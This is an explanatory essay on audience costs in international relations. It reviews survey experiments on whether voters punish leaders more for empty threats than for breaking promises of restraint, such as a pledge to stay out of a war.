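# Do publics punish leaders for breaking promises of restraint, or for keeping them?

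## Audience costs and the reverse case of a promise not to act

When a president promises voters that the country will not enter a foreign war and later sends troops, voters can judge both the decision to send troops and the broken promise. These judgments can differ, since a citizen may resent the broken promise and still think the troops had to go. The same can happen with any restraint pledge, meaning a public promise by a leader or state not to do something it could do, such as fight, test a nuclear weapon, or build or deploy an advanced AI system.

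Political scientists use the term "audience cost" for the domestic support a leader loses by breaking a public commitment. Most of the evidence concerns leaders who threaten force and then do nothing, and it applies to promises of restraint less easily than one might expect.

*Backing Out or Backing In?* (Levy, McKoy and colleagues, 2015), a study of broken commitments, opens with an early example from Abraham Lincoln's first months in office. In his inaugural address of 1861, during the secession crisis, Lincoln declared that there would be no invasion of the Southern states. After the bombardment of Fort Sumter on 12 April, he imposed a blockade but repeated the promise, and wrote to a Maryland congressman that he had no purpose to invade Virginia. At the end of June he called two councils of war to authorise an attack on Southern forces at Manassas Junction, in Virginia, and on 21 July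 the Union lost the battle there. Nobody polled the North that summer, so we can only guess how much support Lincoln lost by breaking his promise. Fort Sumter makes the guess harder because it gave Northerners a reason to want an invasion.

### How a penalty at home could make words credible abroad

The formal theory starts with Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), which models an international crisis as a contest of endurance. At any point, each leader can attack, raise the stakes or give way. A leader who gives way incurs audience costs, which grow the longer the public confrontation lasts. These costs range from lower popularity to loss of office and, at the extreme, prison or execution. As Levy and colleagues point out, Fearon's penalty is separate from the public's view of the issue in dispute. It comes from concern about the country's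 lost "credibility, face, or honor".

Such a penalty might make a government's threats believable. Any government can say that it will fight, so a rival has little reason to believe it. Suppose that fighting would leave a leader worse off by an amount *c* than letting the matter drop, counting lives, money and the risk of defeat. If nothing else affects her choice, she will let it drop, and a rival who can work this out will ignore her threat. Now suppose that voters withdraw an amount *a* of support from a leader who threatens in public and then does nothing. After a public threat, she loses *a* if she backs down and *c* if she fights, so she prefers to fight whenever *a* is larger.

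The penalty also affects which leaders make threats. A leader who would never fight, because her *c* is enormous, risks *a* by bluffing and so has a reason to keep quiet. The leaders who do issue threats are therefore more likely than the rest to mean them. In Fearon's model, this is how audience costs let each side learn whether the other would choose war over a settlement. Using a model that includes the leader's re-election, Smith (1998) similarly concluded in *International Crises and Domestic Politics* that declarations with no inherent penalty are credible only if leaders suffer at home for failing to fulfil them.

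Fearon argued that once a crisis has begun, differences in audience costs directly affect who backs down, but publicly visible differences in military strength and interests do not. He concluded that the side with the stronger domestic audience, typically a democracy, is less likely to back down and can therefore signal its intentions more clearly.

All of this depends on the size of the penalty. If *a* is smaller than *c*, the leader still prefers to back down, and a rival who knows this can still call her bluff. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, made this criticism of the early experiments, which had shown that voters penalise empty threats but had not compared the penalty with the political cost of going to war.

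### Why the historical record understates the penalty

Counting how many leaders lost office after making a threat and backing down is a misleading test of audience costs. *Looking for Audience Costs* (Schultz 2001) explains that these costs are visible only when a leader incurs them, and that leaders anticipate them. A leader who would face a ruinous penalty for backing down either makes no threat or carries it out. The leaders who are seen to back down are therefore disproportionately those who had little to fear from doing so.

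Schultz found that tests based on observed cases understate both the average audience cost and the gap between democracies and other governments, because the leaders who would be punished most for an empty threat avoid making one. If half of all leaders would lose the next election over an empty threat and the other half would suffer only a week of bad press, only the second half would bluff. A historian studying those bluffs would find nothing worse than bad press and conclude that voters hardly care. Schultz used a formal model, short case studies and Monte Carlo simulations, which draw many artificial histories at random from the model.

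One way around this problem is to estimate the penalties that leaders avoided. *Detecting Audience Costs in International Disputes* (2015) does this with a structural model, which expresses the leaders' decision problem in equations and is used to estimate the penalties that would best explain their choices. In its estimates, leaders of various regime types face some audience costs, and democratic leaders face larger ones. These estimates are only as reliable as the model's assumptions about that decision problem. The selection argument itself also has a weakness, because a record with few punished bluffers is about as consistent with severe penalties as with none.

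The political effect of breaking a promise of restraint is also hard to isolate, because leaders who expect voters to hold them to such a promise may decline to make one. A further difficulty is that leaders seldom break these promises without provocation. Woodrow Wilson campaigned in 1916 on having kept the United States out of the First World War, then took the country into it the next spring, after Germany had resumed unrestricted submarine warfare. Voters judged his reversal together with the provocation, and there is no comparison case in which he went to war for the same reasons without having campaigned on peace.

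### The standard experiment

A survey experiment supplies the missing comparison. Researchers write several versions of a short invented story (the scenario), randomly assign one to each respondent, and ask everyone the same questions. With enough respondents, each group contains roughly the same share of Republicans, pacifists, pensioners and people who dislike presidents in general. Any difference between the groups' answers must therefore come from the stories or from chance, and statisticians can estimate how much chance is likely to contribute. The method also removes Schultz's problem, because the researcher, rather than a calculating politician, decides when the president breaks a promise.

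Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, introduced the field's standard design and described the results as the first direct evidence of audience costs. His respondents read that a foreign country had invaded its neighbour. In one version, the president said the United States would stay out, and it did. In another, the president threatened to use force against the invader but did nothing when the invasion continued. The United States does not fight in either version, so the material outcome is the same and only the president's words differ.

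Tomz also varied how far the president went before backing down. Some presidents only spoke, while others displayed force or used it in a limited way. He also changed the invader's type of government, motive and power, and the American interests at stake, so that the result would not depend on the details of one crisis. Respondents then said whether they approved of how the president had handled the situation.

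Approval was 16 percentage points lower for the president who made an empty threat, and Levy and colleagues use this figure as the benchmark for their own results. Tomz found the penalty across a wide range of conditions and throughout the population. It rose with the level of escalation and was especially large among politically active citizens, whom a leader has most reason to fear.

The direction of the effect has held up well since. Bassan-Nygate, Renshon and colleagues (2025), in *The Generalizability of IR Experiments beyond the United States*, ran an audience-cost experiment simultaneously in Brazil, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Nigeria and the United States, with around three thousand attentive respondents in each country. The penalty appeared in all seven countries, but on average it was about half as large as in the original American research, so the 16-point estimate is less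 certain than the direction of the effect.

In these experiments, respondents spend a minute or two considering an imaginary president who faces no opposition party or hostile press. They then give a first reaction, which is quite different from a vote. Surveys of citizens also cannot show whether presidents anticipate the penalty or whether foreign governments notice it. The theory depends on the answers, but Levy and colleagues concede that experiments are poorly suited to finding them.

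### Turning the case round

In Tomz's design, the comparison president promises that the country will stay out and then keeps it out. Experimenters had stopped there, but Levy and colleagues argue that experiments should also consider a president who makes that promise and then goes in. They call this "backing in", as against "backing out", where a leader threatens to act and then does not. If voters dislike inconsistency as such, both should reduce support, and Levy and colleagues' experiment includes both.

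Whether voters punish leaders in both cases depends on what they object to. In Tomz's study, 72 per cent of those who disapproved said it was because the president had said one thing and done another. The share falls to 61 per cent when those who thought him incompetent for misreading the situation are excluded. According to Levy and colleagues, most of Tomz's respondents worried about the country's reputation for resolve, and only a minority mentioned honesty for its own sake. By contrast, *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy*, a 2019 post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, reports research with Nicholas Sambanis in which audiences cared more about whether the leader seemed competent than about the nation's reputation. The post concludes that earlier work had overestimated audience costs.

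These motives all give people reason to punish a leader who breaks a threat, but they don't all do so when a leader breaks a pledge of restraint. A president who promised to stay out and then fights is as inconsistent as one who threatened to fight and then stayed out, but he hardly looks irresolute. Whether he looks incompetent depends on whether people think he blundered or learned something.

Let *a* now stand for the inconsistency cost, the part of the public's disapproval caused by the gap between the leader's words and deeds, and assume for the moment that it is equally large for threats and pledges. Let *v* be the support a leader gains by acting, whatever she said beforehand. It depends on citizens' policy preference, their view of the action itself, so it is high among hawks, who are more favourable to the use of force, and low or negative among doves. A leader who backs out of a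 threat incurs *a* and forgoes *v*, so she carries out the threat when *a* + *v* is greater than *c*, the cost of fighting. A leader who backs in, by acting after pledging not to, incurs *a* but gains *v*. If *g* is whatever else she gains from acting, such as a military advantage, she keeps her pledge only when *a* − *v* is greater than *g*.

Suppose, for illustration, that *a* is 15 points of approval and *v* is 10. Backing out then lowers the leader's approval by 25 points, and backing in lowers it by 5. If *v* is 20 instead, backing in raises her approval by 5 points. Tomz's comparison cannot show which case a leader faces, because both of his presidents end up doing nothing and *v* cancels out.

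The two kinds of commitment also differ in form. A threat usually specifies both a trigger and a response, for example that the United States will send forces if the attack continues. A promise to stay out often has no stated conditions. Levy and colleagues suspect that many people silently add "at this time" to such a promise, and so don't see a later intervention as a flat contradiction. The words "under no circumstances" would leave less room for that reading. A threat is tested once, when the rival defies it, but a leader who makes an open-ended promise has to keep it through each new provocation, with no point at which it has been fulfilled. Scholars have written little about these differences. Robert Jervis remarked in 1991 that almost nobody had written about the value of a reputation for keeping promises, and Levy and colleagues found little change more than twenty years later.

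A rival state should care about the sign and size of *a* − *v*. If publics punish the breach, the pledge carries information, because a leader who means to break it has a reason not to give it, and one who has given it has a reason to keep it. The rival can then hold back somewhat further than it otherwise would, provided that *g* is not too large. If publics are indifferent, breaking the pledge carries no electoral penalty, and the rival would do better to ignore the speech and study what the other side stands to gain by acting, or to ask for inspections. If publics reward the breach, elections give even a leader who would rather keep her word a reason to break it. Fearon's advantage for democracies would then become a handicap, since the voters who make a democracy's threats believable would make its promises of restraint harder to believe.

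A value near zero would be the hardest to interpret. It could mean that nobody cares, or that many people resent the broken promise and about as many approve of the policy. A rival would want to know which, because an attack or a new weapon can change people's opinion of the policy within a week without changing their view of broken promises.

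## What it costs a leader to break a promise not to fight

The experiment by Levy and colleagues gives a first estimate of that value. Between June and August 2014 they paid 2,226 Americans to read a short story about an international crisis and judge how the president had handled it. The participants came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, and were not representative of the country. In the sample, 86 per cent were under 44, compared with 44 per cent of American adults, and men and graduates were overrepresented. The results were much the same when Levy and colleagues repeated the analysis within subgroups, such as those based on gender or level of education.

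All respondents read that a foreign country had invaded its neighbour. Levy and colleagues kept the invader's power and motives fixed, which Tomz had varied, so that more people would read each version. About half the respondents then read that the president "said the United States would stay out of the conflict", and the other half read that the president had threatened to send forces to help push out the invader if the attack continued. The attack continued, and the president either sent forces or did not.

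The wording is deliberately neutral. No version says the president "backed down" or "stood firm", because such phrases would hint at the right answer. The story also ends with the president's decision, so readers didn't learn whether the troops won or how many of them died.

Two more groups read about a president who changed course and gave a reason. In one version, the president had promised to stay out, but new information suggested that involvement was in the country's interests, and military experts agreed that the country should go in. In the other, the president had threatened to go in, but new information suggested that involvement was not in the country's interests, and military experts agreed that the country should stay out. Levy and colleagues took this wording from a 2012 experiment by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz on excuses for abandoning a threat.

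The table below shows the share of each group that somewhat or strongly approved of how the president handled the situation. The brackets contain 95 per cent confidence intervals, which indicate how far off each figure could plausibly be because of sampling error.

| What the president said | What the president did | New information | Respondents | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would stay out | Stayed out | None | 369 | 51% (46–57) |
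| Would stay out | Sent forces (backing in) | None | 372 | 41% (36–46) |
| Would stay out | Sent forces (backing in) | Favoured going in | 370 | 51% (46–56) |
| Would send forces | Sent forces | None | 365 | 53% (47–58) |
| Would send forces | Stayed out (backing out) | None | 372 | 29% (24–33) |
| Would send forces | Stayed out (backing out) | Favoured staying out | 378 | 65% (61–70) |

People who had no view, or only leaned one way, count as not approving, so 41 per cent approval doesn't mean that the other 59 per cent objected.

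Levy and colleagues measured the penalty for inconsistency by comparing presidents who took the same action after saying different things. Among presidents who sent forces without citing new information, approval was 12 points lower for the one who had promised to stay out than for the one who had threatened to go in (interval 4 to 19 points). Among presidents who stayed out, approval was 22 points lower for the one who had threatened to go in than for the one who had promised to stay out (interval 16 to 30 points). Respondents punished the broken promise of restraint about half as much as the unfulfilled threat, and the difference between the two penalties is statistically significant.

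### What a president gains by keeping the promise

A president who has already promised to stay out, rather than threatened to go in, can only keep the promise or break it. Approval is 51 per cent if the president keeps it and 41 per cent if the president breaks it, a difference of 10 points. With groups of this size, the 95 per cent interval around that difference runs from about 3 to 17 points.

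The 10 points are the sum of a policy part and a consistency part:

(stayed out as promised − went in as threatened) + (went in as threatened − went in despite the promise)

= (51 − 53) + (53 − 41)

= −2 + 12

= 10

The first bracket compares two presidents who kept their word, one by staying out and the other by fighting, so it reflects policy preference. Respondents were close to indifferent, approving of the intervention 2 points more than of staying out, a difference that sampling error could easily explain. The second bracket compares two presidents who fought, only one of whom had promised not to. In the earlier notation, the support gained by acting (*v*) is 2 points, the inconsistency cost (*a*) is 12, and *a* − *v* is 10.

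Almost all the reward for keeping the promise thus came from consistency, but only because this public had no strong view of this war. If 65 per cent had approved of a president who threatened to go in and did, a president who promised to stay out and then went in would have won 53 per cent approval, even with the same 12-point penalty. A president who kept the promise to stay out would probably have won no more than the original 51 per cent.

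When a president has threatened to go in, policy and consistency both favour following through, whereas they conflict after a promise to stay out. The president gets 53 per cent for going in and 29 per cent for backing out. Keeping the threat is therefore worth 24 points, 2 from policy and 22 from consistency. On these figures, keeping a public threat is worth more than twice as much to a president as keeping a public promise to stay out. A rival who takes American threats seriously because breaking them loses a president support at home would be wrong to give an American promise of restraint the same weight.

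### The president who says nothing

None of the six groups read about a president who made no statement and then sent troops. Levy and colleagues recognise that silence might produce a different response and list it among the questions for later research. The 12 points are the difference between a broken promise and a fulfilled threat, and a threat may itself change a president's approval, so the broken promise may not account for all of them.

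The threat itself could raise or lower approval. Some people may like a president to warn an invader before sending troops, while others may dislike threats of force even from a president who means them. Suppose that 47 per cent would have approved of a president who sent troops without saying anything beforehand. Breaking the promise would then have lowered approval by 6 points, and giving a warning would have raised it by 6. If the figure were 58 per cent, breaking the promise would have lowered approval by 17 points and making the threat would have lowered it by 5.

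The second possibility would also remove the difference between the penalties for breaking a promise and breaking a threat. If making a threat loses a president 5 points whatever the president does next, then the threat itself accounts for 5 of the 22 points lost by backing out. That leaves 17 for the inconsistency, the same as for backing in. A fairly mild distaste for threats would therefore be enough to explain why respondents seemed to forgive a broken promise of restraint more easily than an empty threat. They would have minded both breaches equally, and preferred intervention by about 7 points rather than the 2 that the results suggest.

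The 10-point reward doesn't have this problem, because both presidents in that comparison said the same thing at the start. The 24-point reward for carrying out a threat doesn't have it either. The totals are what matter for judging whether a pledge will hold, and they are more reliable than the split into policy and consistency. The split matters more for predicting what would happen in a different crisis, where people might care much more or less about the policy.

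### When the president cites new information

New information raised approval of the president who broke the promise and went in from 41 to 51 per cent, the same as for the president who kept it. The reward for keeping the promise fell from 10 points to zero, give or take about 7. The president who broke the promise was now only 2 points behind the one who had threatened to go in and did, a gap well within the range of chance.

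The new information had a far larger effect on a broken threat, raising approval for backing out from 29 to 65 per cent. That is 14 points above approval for a president who had said from the beginning that the country would stay out. If the information had served only as an excuse, it could at most have cancelled the penalty and brought approval back to about 51 per cent. It must also have persuaded some respondents that staying out was the better policy, or earned the president credit for listening to evidence.

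Respondents who read about backing in may have been persuaded in the same way. They read that intervention was in the national interest and that military experts supported it, which are arguments for intervening as well as reasons for changing one's mind. The president who threatened to go in and did so scored 53 per cent without such arguments. If the same endorsement would have raised that score to 63, the president who broke the promise was still 12 points behind, and the information did not reduce the penalty for inconsistency. If the endorsement would have made no difference to that score, the penalty had almost disappeared. Testing this would require another group, in which a president threatens to go in, hears that the experts agree, and goes in.

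In a smaller follow-up survey, Levy and colleagues tested the intelligence and the experts' endorsement separately. Each reduced the penalty for inconsistency on its own, and the intelligence reduced it slightly more.

The comparison also lacks a case in which the president hears the argument for intervening and keeps the promise anyway. The 51 per cent for staying out came from people who had read nothing in favour of intervention. A president who stayed out against the advice of military experts would probably have received less support. If so, a president given that advice would have gained support by breaking the promise.

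### Why backing in might cost less

Levy and colleagues had no theory that predicted which breach would hurt a leader more, and they offer two explanations after the fact. One is that respondents excuse the breach by assuming the president had new information. Among respondents who had read nothing about new information, those who read about backing in were 8 points more likely than those who read about backing out to think the president had received some, with an interval of 2 to 14.

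An 8-point difference in how many people assumed there was new information probably explains little of the 10-point gap between the two penalties. Reading about new information raised approval of backing out by 36 points, the larger of the two effects. If assuming it had the same effect, 8 more people in every hundred doing so would add only about 3 points of approval. This calculation is crude because it ignores how firmly people believed in the information and what they imagined it to be. Levy and colleagues concede that the explanation also leaves open why people assume a good reason for entering a war more readily than for staying out of one. Perhaps people think a president wouldn't send troops without some reason but could do nothing without one.

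Levy and colleagues' other explanation is that many people may silently add "at this time" to a promise to stay out. The story easily allowed that reading, because the president merely "said" that the country would stay out, without making a vow, signing a text or ruling out a change of mind. The 10-point reward is therefore an estimate for a rather weak pledge, and they left the comparison of different wordings to another study.

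The share of respondents who called the president incompetent was also more than 30 points higher when the president backed out than when the president stayed out as promised. The shares who saw damage to America's reputation, or who doubted that other countries would believe the president's future threats and promises, were higher by similar amounts.

The share of respondents who thought the president incompetent was only 8 points higher when the president backed in than when the president went in as threatened, and there was little sign of concern about reputation. But the share who thought other countries would be unlikely to believe the president in future again rose by more than 30 points. This fits the suspicion that a leader who breaks a promise of restraint doesn't look weak. Levy and colleagues point out that people may take a country's "reputation" in security matters to mean its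 resolve, in which case going to war after promising not to wouldn't harm it.

Respondents thought that backing in had damaged the president's credibility about as much as backing out had, but approval fell by only 12 points after backing in and 22 after backing out. Many of those who saw the damage must either have disapproved of the president already or thought that it was no reason to withdraw their support. Levy and colleagues conclude that worries about credibility are a prominent reason why people punish both breaches. The figures are compatible with that, but they show only that the same story lowered both approval and confidence in the president's word, not that the loss of confidence caused the loss of approval. Someone who dislikes a president's decision may rate the president lower on every question that follows. Levy and colleagues call these results a first cut and advise caution.

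A later round of the survey added a question on whether the president had acted morally. Respondents rated both inconsistent presidents lower here as well, and the drop was again smaller for backing in. They judged both less harshly when the president cited new information.

### A replication without the penalty

*Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, reports a repeat of the experiment in July and August 2021. The president again lost support for backing out. But respondents were no less supportive of a president who backed in, by fighting after promising to stay out, than of one who had behaved consistently.

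If the 2021 result is right, voters give little reason to believe a leader's promise of restraint. The consistency part would be zero, so the reward for keeping the promise would be only the policy part, which was −2 points in the 2014 figures. Voters would then hold a president to the promise only when they opposed the war anyway, and their opposition would give the president a political reason to stay out even without a promise.

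However, the 2014 experiment found a penalty of 12 points with groups of about 370 people, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large only about once in a thousand experiments. The result also passed peer review, and Levy and colleagues published the data so that others could check it. But luck and selective reporting often make first estimates of an effect too high, and a replication is less exposed to both because it starts with a fixed design and a known target.

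The two results conflict less if the true penalty lies between them. An experiment with groups as large as those of 2014 would detect a real penalty of 12 points about nine times in ten. It would detect one of 6 points fewer than four times in ten, and the rest of the time the result would not be significant. A 6-point penalty is quite plausible, since the penalty for empty threats also shrank by about half when Bassan-Nygate and colleagues retested it. With a 6-point penalty for inconsistency and the same policy preference, keeping a promise to stay out would be worth about 4 points, which a president with any serious reason to fight could ignore.

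*Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* also raises the possibility that inconsistency matters to the public in some periods or contexts and not in others. The timing of the surveys is a reason to consider this. When the first survey ran in the summer of 2014, Americans had recently seen Barack Obama call the use of chemical weapons in Syria a red line and then not strike when the Syrian government crossed it. The 2021 survey overlapped with the withdrawal from Afghanistan. But events like these reach every group in an experiment, so they would change the measured penalty only if they made people more or less sensitive to inconsistency itself. Two surveys seven years apart are too few to tell whether that happened.

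Both experiments found a penalty for backing out (threatening to fight and then not fighting), as many others have. The evidence on whether there is a penalty for backing in (promising not to fight and then fighting) consists of one positive result and one null result, both from the United States.

Researchers have since continued to study mainly threats. In *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, Takei, Moon and Imada (2026) studied whether people in a rival country expect the penalty at all. In October 2025 they asked 1,404 Americans to imagine a dispute over an American military base abroad. In one version, the leader of a hostile country threatened to remove the base by force and then did nothing. In the other, the leader made no threat and did nothing. Respondents judged how that leader's own people would react.

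Respondents expected approval to be 28.6 points lower after the empty threat. This is more than the 16 and 22 points by which Americans in the earlier experiments had lowered their approval of their own president, although the stories differ too much for an exact comparison. The expected drop was similar whether the hostile country was a democracy (27 points) or a dictatorship (30 points). This fits poorly with Fearon's view that democracies can signal more clearly because their leaders have more to fear at home. The respondents were ordinary citizens, not foreign ministers, but their answers suggest that outsiders expect a leader to lose support at home for making an empty threat.

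Takei and colleagues did not include a leader who promises restraint and then attacks, so there is no comparable figure for such promises. If people applied the same expectation to a rival's promise not to act, they would expect that country's voters to punish a broken promise more than twice as heavily as Americans punished their own president in 2014.

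## Whether people object to the broken word or to the policy

When a president threatens an invader and then does nothing, voters may object to the broken word, the threat of war, or both. Tomz's experiment could not separate these reactions, because the president in its comparison group neither threatened anyone nor broke a promise. If much of the 16-point penalty Tomz found was a reaction to the threat, voters care less about consistency than that figure suggests, and they would punish a leader less for breaking a promise of restraint.

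Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, argued that voters punish leaders both for breaking their word and for the policy itself, and ran an experiment to measure each penalty. They added a third president to Tomz's two, one who makes the same threat and carries it out. Trager and Vavreck had already measured approval of a president who goes to war, in two large, representative surveys, but Kertzer and Brutger used that outcome to separate the two penalties.

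About 940 Americans read one of the three stories. *The Generalizability of IR Experiments*, the supplement to the seven-country replication by Bassan-Nygate and colleagues, lists the results beside its own. On a seven-point approval scale, the president who made an empty threat scored 1.36 points below the one who stayed out. The president who fought allows that gap to be split in two:

(threatened and did nothing − stayed out)

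= (threatened and fought − stayed out) + (threatened and did nothing − threatened and fought)

= −0.56 − 0.80

= −1.36

Kertzer and Brutger split the penalty into a belligerence cost of 0.56 and an inconsistency cost of 0.80. The belligerence cost compares two presidents who kept their word, only one of whom threatened force and used it. The inconsistency cost compares two presidents who made the same threat, which only one carried out. Belligerence therefore accounted for about two-fifths of the penalty, and Kertzer and Brutger concluded that the usual design may overestimate how much people care about inconsistency.

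Neither comparison measures only what its name suggests. The president who incurs the belligerence cost has both threatened and fought a war, so the 0.56 includes whatever people thought of the war itself. The inconsistency cost compares a president who fought with one who did not, and a respondent who wanted the invader stopped would prefer the one who fought even if she did not mind broken promises. Levy and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing presidents who took the same action after making different statements.

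The earlier notation makes the difficulty easier to see. There, *a* is the cost of inconsistency and *v* is the support a leader gains by acting. Let *t* be the support a leader gains by making a threat, which is negative if people dislike threats. Then:

belligerence comparison = *v* + *t*

inconsistency comparison = −(*a* + *v*)

whole penalty = *t* − *a*

The popularity of the war, *v*, has opposite signs in the two parts, so it cancels when they are added. A public that badly wants to fight will therefore seem to reward belligerence and punish inconsistency severely, even if it minds leaders breaking their word no more than other publics do.

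### The same three presidents in seven countries

The replication by Bassan-Nygate and colleagues gives some idea of how much this matters. They registered their hypotheses and main analyses before collecting the data, which makes it hard to search for a favorable result afterwards. They chose only democracies, since the theory concerns voters, and favored larger economies. They included a country from each major region and checked that the seven countries differed in military spending, their proxy for hawkishness.

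In late January and early February 2023, about a thousand people in each of the seven countries read each of the three stories. The wording changed only where it had to, with "Chancellor" or "Prime Minister" replacing "President". Kertzer and Brutger had also varied whether the president was a Republican or a Democrat, but the replication left out the party. Each person also judged three other situations, one of them about torture and international law.

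Bassan-Nygate and colleagues set out to test the direction of the effect, not its size. The average penalty for an empty threat, broken down in the table, was 0.66 points on the seven-point scale. Hawkishness is each sample's average on a 1-to-5 scale the researchers built from respondents' answers.

| Sample | Hawkishness | Belligerence (threatened and fought, against stayed out) | Inconsistency (threatened and did nothing, against threatened and fought) | Whole penalty (threatened and did nothing, against stayed out) |
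|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 2.7 | −0.07 | −0.79 | −0.87 |
| Germany | 2.5 | −0.50 | −0.42 | −0.91 |
| India | 3.5 | +0.53 | −0.82 | −0.29 |
| Israel | 3.3 | −0.55 | −0.20 | −0.75 |
| Japan | 2.2 | +0.08 | −0.73 | −0.65 |
| Nigeria | 3.1 | +1.44 | −1.96 | −0.52 |
| United States | 3.3 | +0.38 | −1.02 | −0.64 |
| All seven | 2.9 | +0.19 | −0.85 | −0.66 |
| Kertzer and Brutger (United States) | – | −0.56 | −0.80 | −1.36 |

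The belligerence cost varied across countries. Germans and Israelis punished the leader who threatened and fought, while Indians, Nigerians and Americans rewarded that leader. The effects in Brazil and Japan were indistinguishable from zero, as was the average across countries. The American result also changed sign between the two studies. Bassan-Nygate and colleagues suggest that the war in Ukraine may have made Americans more supportive of intervention in their scenario, which also involved a country invading its neighbour.

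The inconsistency cost has the same sign in every country, which is consistent with people punishing a broken word, but it is almost ten times as large in Nigeria as in Israel. Nigerians probably don't mind a broken word ten times as much as Israelis do, but they were far keener on the intervention. Across the seven countries, the apparent inconsistency cost tends to rise with the reward for fighting, as we would expect if *v* is part of both. Chance could produce some of this pattern, because both comparisons include the respondents who read about the leader who fought. But the standard error of each country's estimate is only about 0.08 points, far too small to explain differences of this size.

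The whole penalty, which no longer includes *v*, varies much less and is lower in Nigeria than in Israel. It is the better measure of how people feel about a broken threat, although it still includes their opinion of threats.

On some issues, the public's view of the policy outweighs its objection to the broken word. Casler and Clark (2021) found in *Trade Rage* that Americans punished a president for threatening to raise tariffs but generally supported backing down. Respondents' explanations suggested that they did not want to pay for the tariffs as consumers. Here *v* is so far below zero that voters preferred a president who dropped the threat to one who carried it out.

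### Hawks and doves

A national average can hide opposing reactions that cancel each other out. Kertzer and Brutger expected this, and found that doves punished belligerence while hawks rewarded it. Hawks also punished inconsistency more than doves did. They concluded that how audience costs work, and so what a threat is worth in a crisis, depends a good deal on who the leader's supporters are.

Bassan-Nygate and colleagues found the same pattern when they pooled their seven samples. A leader who threatened and fought scored about half a point lower than one who stayed out among the most dovish respondents, but 0.9 points higher among the most hawkish. The effect changed sign at about 2.4 on the hawkishness scale, a little below the average. The inconsistency cost grew from about 0.4 points among the most dovish to nearly 1.4 among the most hawkish.

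However, the pooled result averages over large differences between countries. Hawkishness strongly affected reactions to belligerence in Germany and Japan, had a weaker effect in the United States and Brazil, and had no detectable effect in India, Israel and Nigeria. Hawkishness also doesn't explain why the countries' averages differ so much. The Israeli sample was among the more hawkish, yet it disliked the intervention more than any other sample did. Bassan-Nygate and colleagues speculate that this was because Israelis saw little national interest in a distant dispute.

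Hawks want the war more, which by itself would make the inconsistency comparison larger for them, so that comparison cannot show that they care more about a leader's word. The whole penalty hardly changed with hawkishness in the pooled data. If hawks and doves feel the same about threats, they mind a broken one about equally. If doves dislike threats and hawks admire them, which seems likelier, then part of the doves' penalty is for making the threat, and hawks do mind the breach more. The three stories cannot settle this because none of them has a leader who fights without threatening first.

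Brutger and Kertzer (2018), in *A Dispositional Theory of Reputation Costs*, used survey experiments and automated text analysis to find out what citizens mean by their country's reputation. Hawks worried that inconsistency would damage it, while doves worried just as much about damage from belligerence and intervention. A dove may therefore sincerely say that a president has harmed the country's reputation by carrying out a threat.

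This casts some doubt on one result from the 2014 experiment, in which respondents saw little harm to America's reputation when a president backed in. Levy and colleagues compared that president with another who had threatened to fight and did. Doves who think that wars ruin the country's reputation would rate both presidents equally low, so the comparison would show no difference. A comparison with a president who promised to stay out and did so might have shown more harm.

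### Whether the leader looks incompetent

Nomikos and Sambanis (2019), in *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?*, doubt that inconsistency explains much of the penalty. They argue that voters judge a leader's competence, meaning the ability to achieve the outcome the audience prefers or expects.

They object that the standard experiment leaves too much for respondents to fill in. Respondents who read that a president threatened an invader and then backed down will wonder whether the president learned something about the enemy or blundered in making the threat. Those who read that the president stayed out from the start will make different guesses. The two groups then differ in how able they think the president is, and the researcher mistakes the effect of that difference for a penalty for inconsistency.

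To test whether reputation was involved, Nomikos and Sambanis randomly assigned Americans to read about either their own president or the leader of a named foreign country. Americans have little reason to worry about another country's honour, so a penalty caused by such worries should disappear when the leader is foreign. In a post on Duck of Minerva, Nomikos reports that the penalty was smaller for foreign leaders but did not disappear. It shrank almost entirely because Americans approved less of foreign leaders who stayed out than of a president who did the same, not because they were more lenient toward foreign leaders who backed down.

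A defender of the reputation theory could reply that people judge a foreign leader by what he has done to his own country's honour. Still, the simpler explanation is that people dislike politicians who say one thing and do another, whatever their country. That would weaken Fearon's account of why people punish leaders, but it would be somewhat encouraging for promises of restraint, since people would also dislike leaders breaking those.

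In their other experiment, some respondents read that the president's Pentagon advisers expected an intervention to succeed, and others read that the advisers expected it to fail. Nomikos reports that apparent incompetence accounted for a 28 per cent drop in approval, far more than inconsistency did. When respondents thought the intervention would succeed, they also thought less of a president who simply stayed out. This reduced the measured audience cost, which is the gap in approval between that president and one who backed down.

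This is good evidence that beliefs about the outcome affect the penalty. It is less clear that voters are punishing incompetence, because of how Nomikos and Sambanis define the word. If competence means delivering the outcome the audience prefers, a voter who wants the invader expelled will find a president incompetent for declining an easy victory. But that voter could equally be described as disagreeing with the policy, and the effect would then belong to *v*.

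Nomikos's own example also depends on whether voters support the policy. He cites a poll in which only 12 per cent of Americans supported a pre-emptive attack on Iran, and infers that voters would not punish a president who threatened Iran and then did nothing. He accepts that leaders can change this by building support for a conflict.

The seven-country replication came later, but it does not answer his objection, because its stories said nothing about whether an intervention would succeed.

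### How hawks and doves might judge a broken promise of restraint

Backing in changes a leader's approval by *v* − *a* relative to keeping the promise. A dove has two reasons to object, since she dislikes both the war (*v* is negative) and the breach. A hawk may resent the breach but welcome the war, so his overall judgment depends on which feeling is stronger.

Experiments have tested half of this prediction. Kertzer and Brutger and the seven-country replication both tested how hawks and doves judge a leader who threatens and then fights, and the difference appeared, though not in every country. Neither study included a leader who promises to stay out and then fights. The 2014 experiment did, but its approval figures combine hawks and doves, and *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* found no penalty for inconsistency in that case. The prediction about how hawks and doves would each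 judge a broken promise of restraint is therefore inferred from how they judge threats.

The seven-country figures allow a rough projection if we assume that people neither like nor dislike threats as such (*t* is zero) and that they mind a broken promise as much as a broken threat. The belligerence comparison then gives *v*, and the whole penalty gives *a*. On these assumptions, a leader who broke a promise to stay out would lose about 1.4 points of approval in Germany, 1.3 in Israel, 0.9 in Brazil, 0.6 in Japan and 0.3 in the United States. She would gain about 0.2 points in India and 0.9 in Nigeria. A foreign government could therefore rely fairly safely on voters to enforce such a promise in some of these countries, but would be quite wrong to do so in others.

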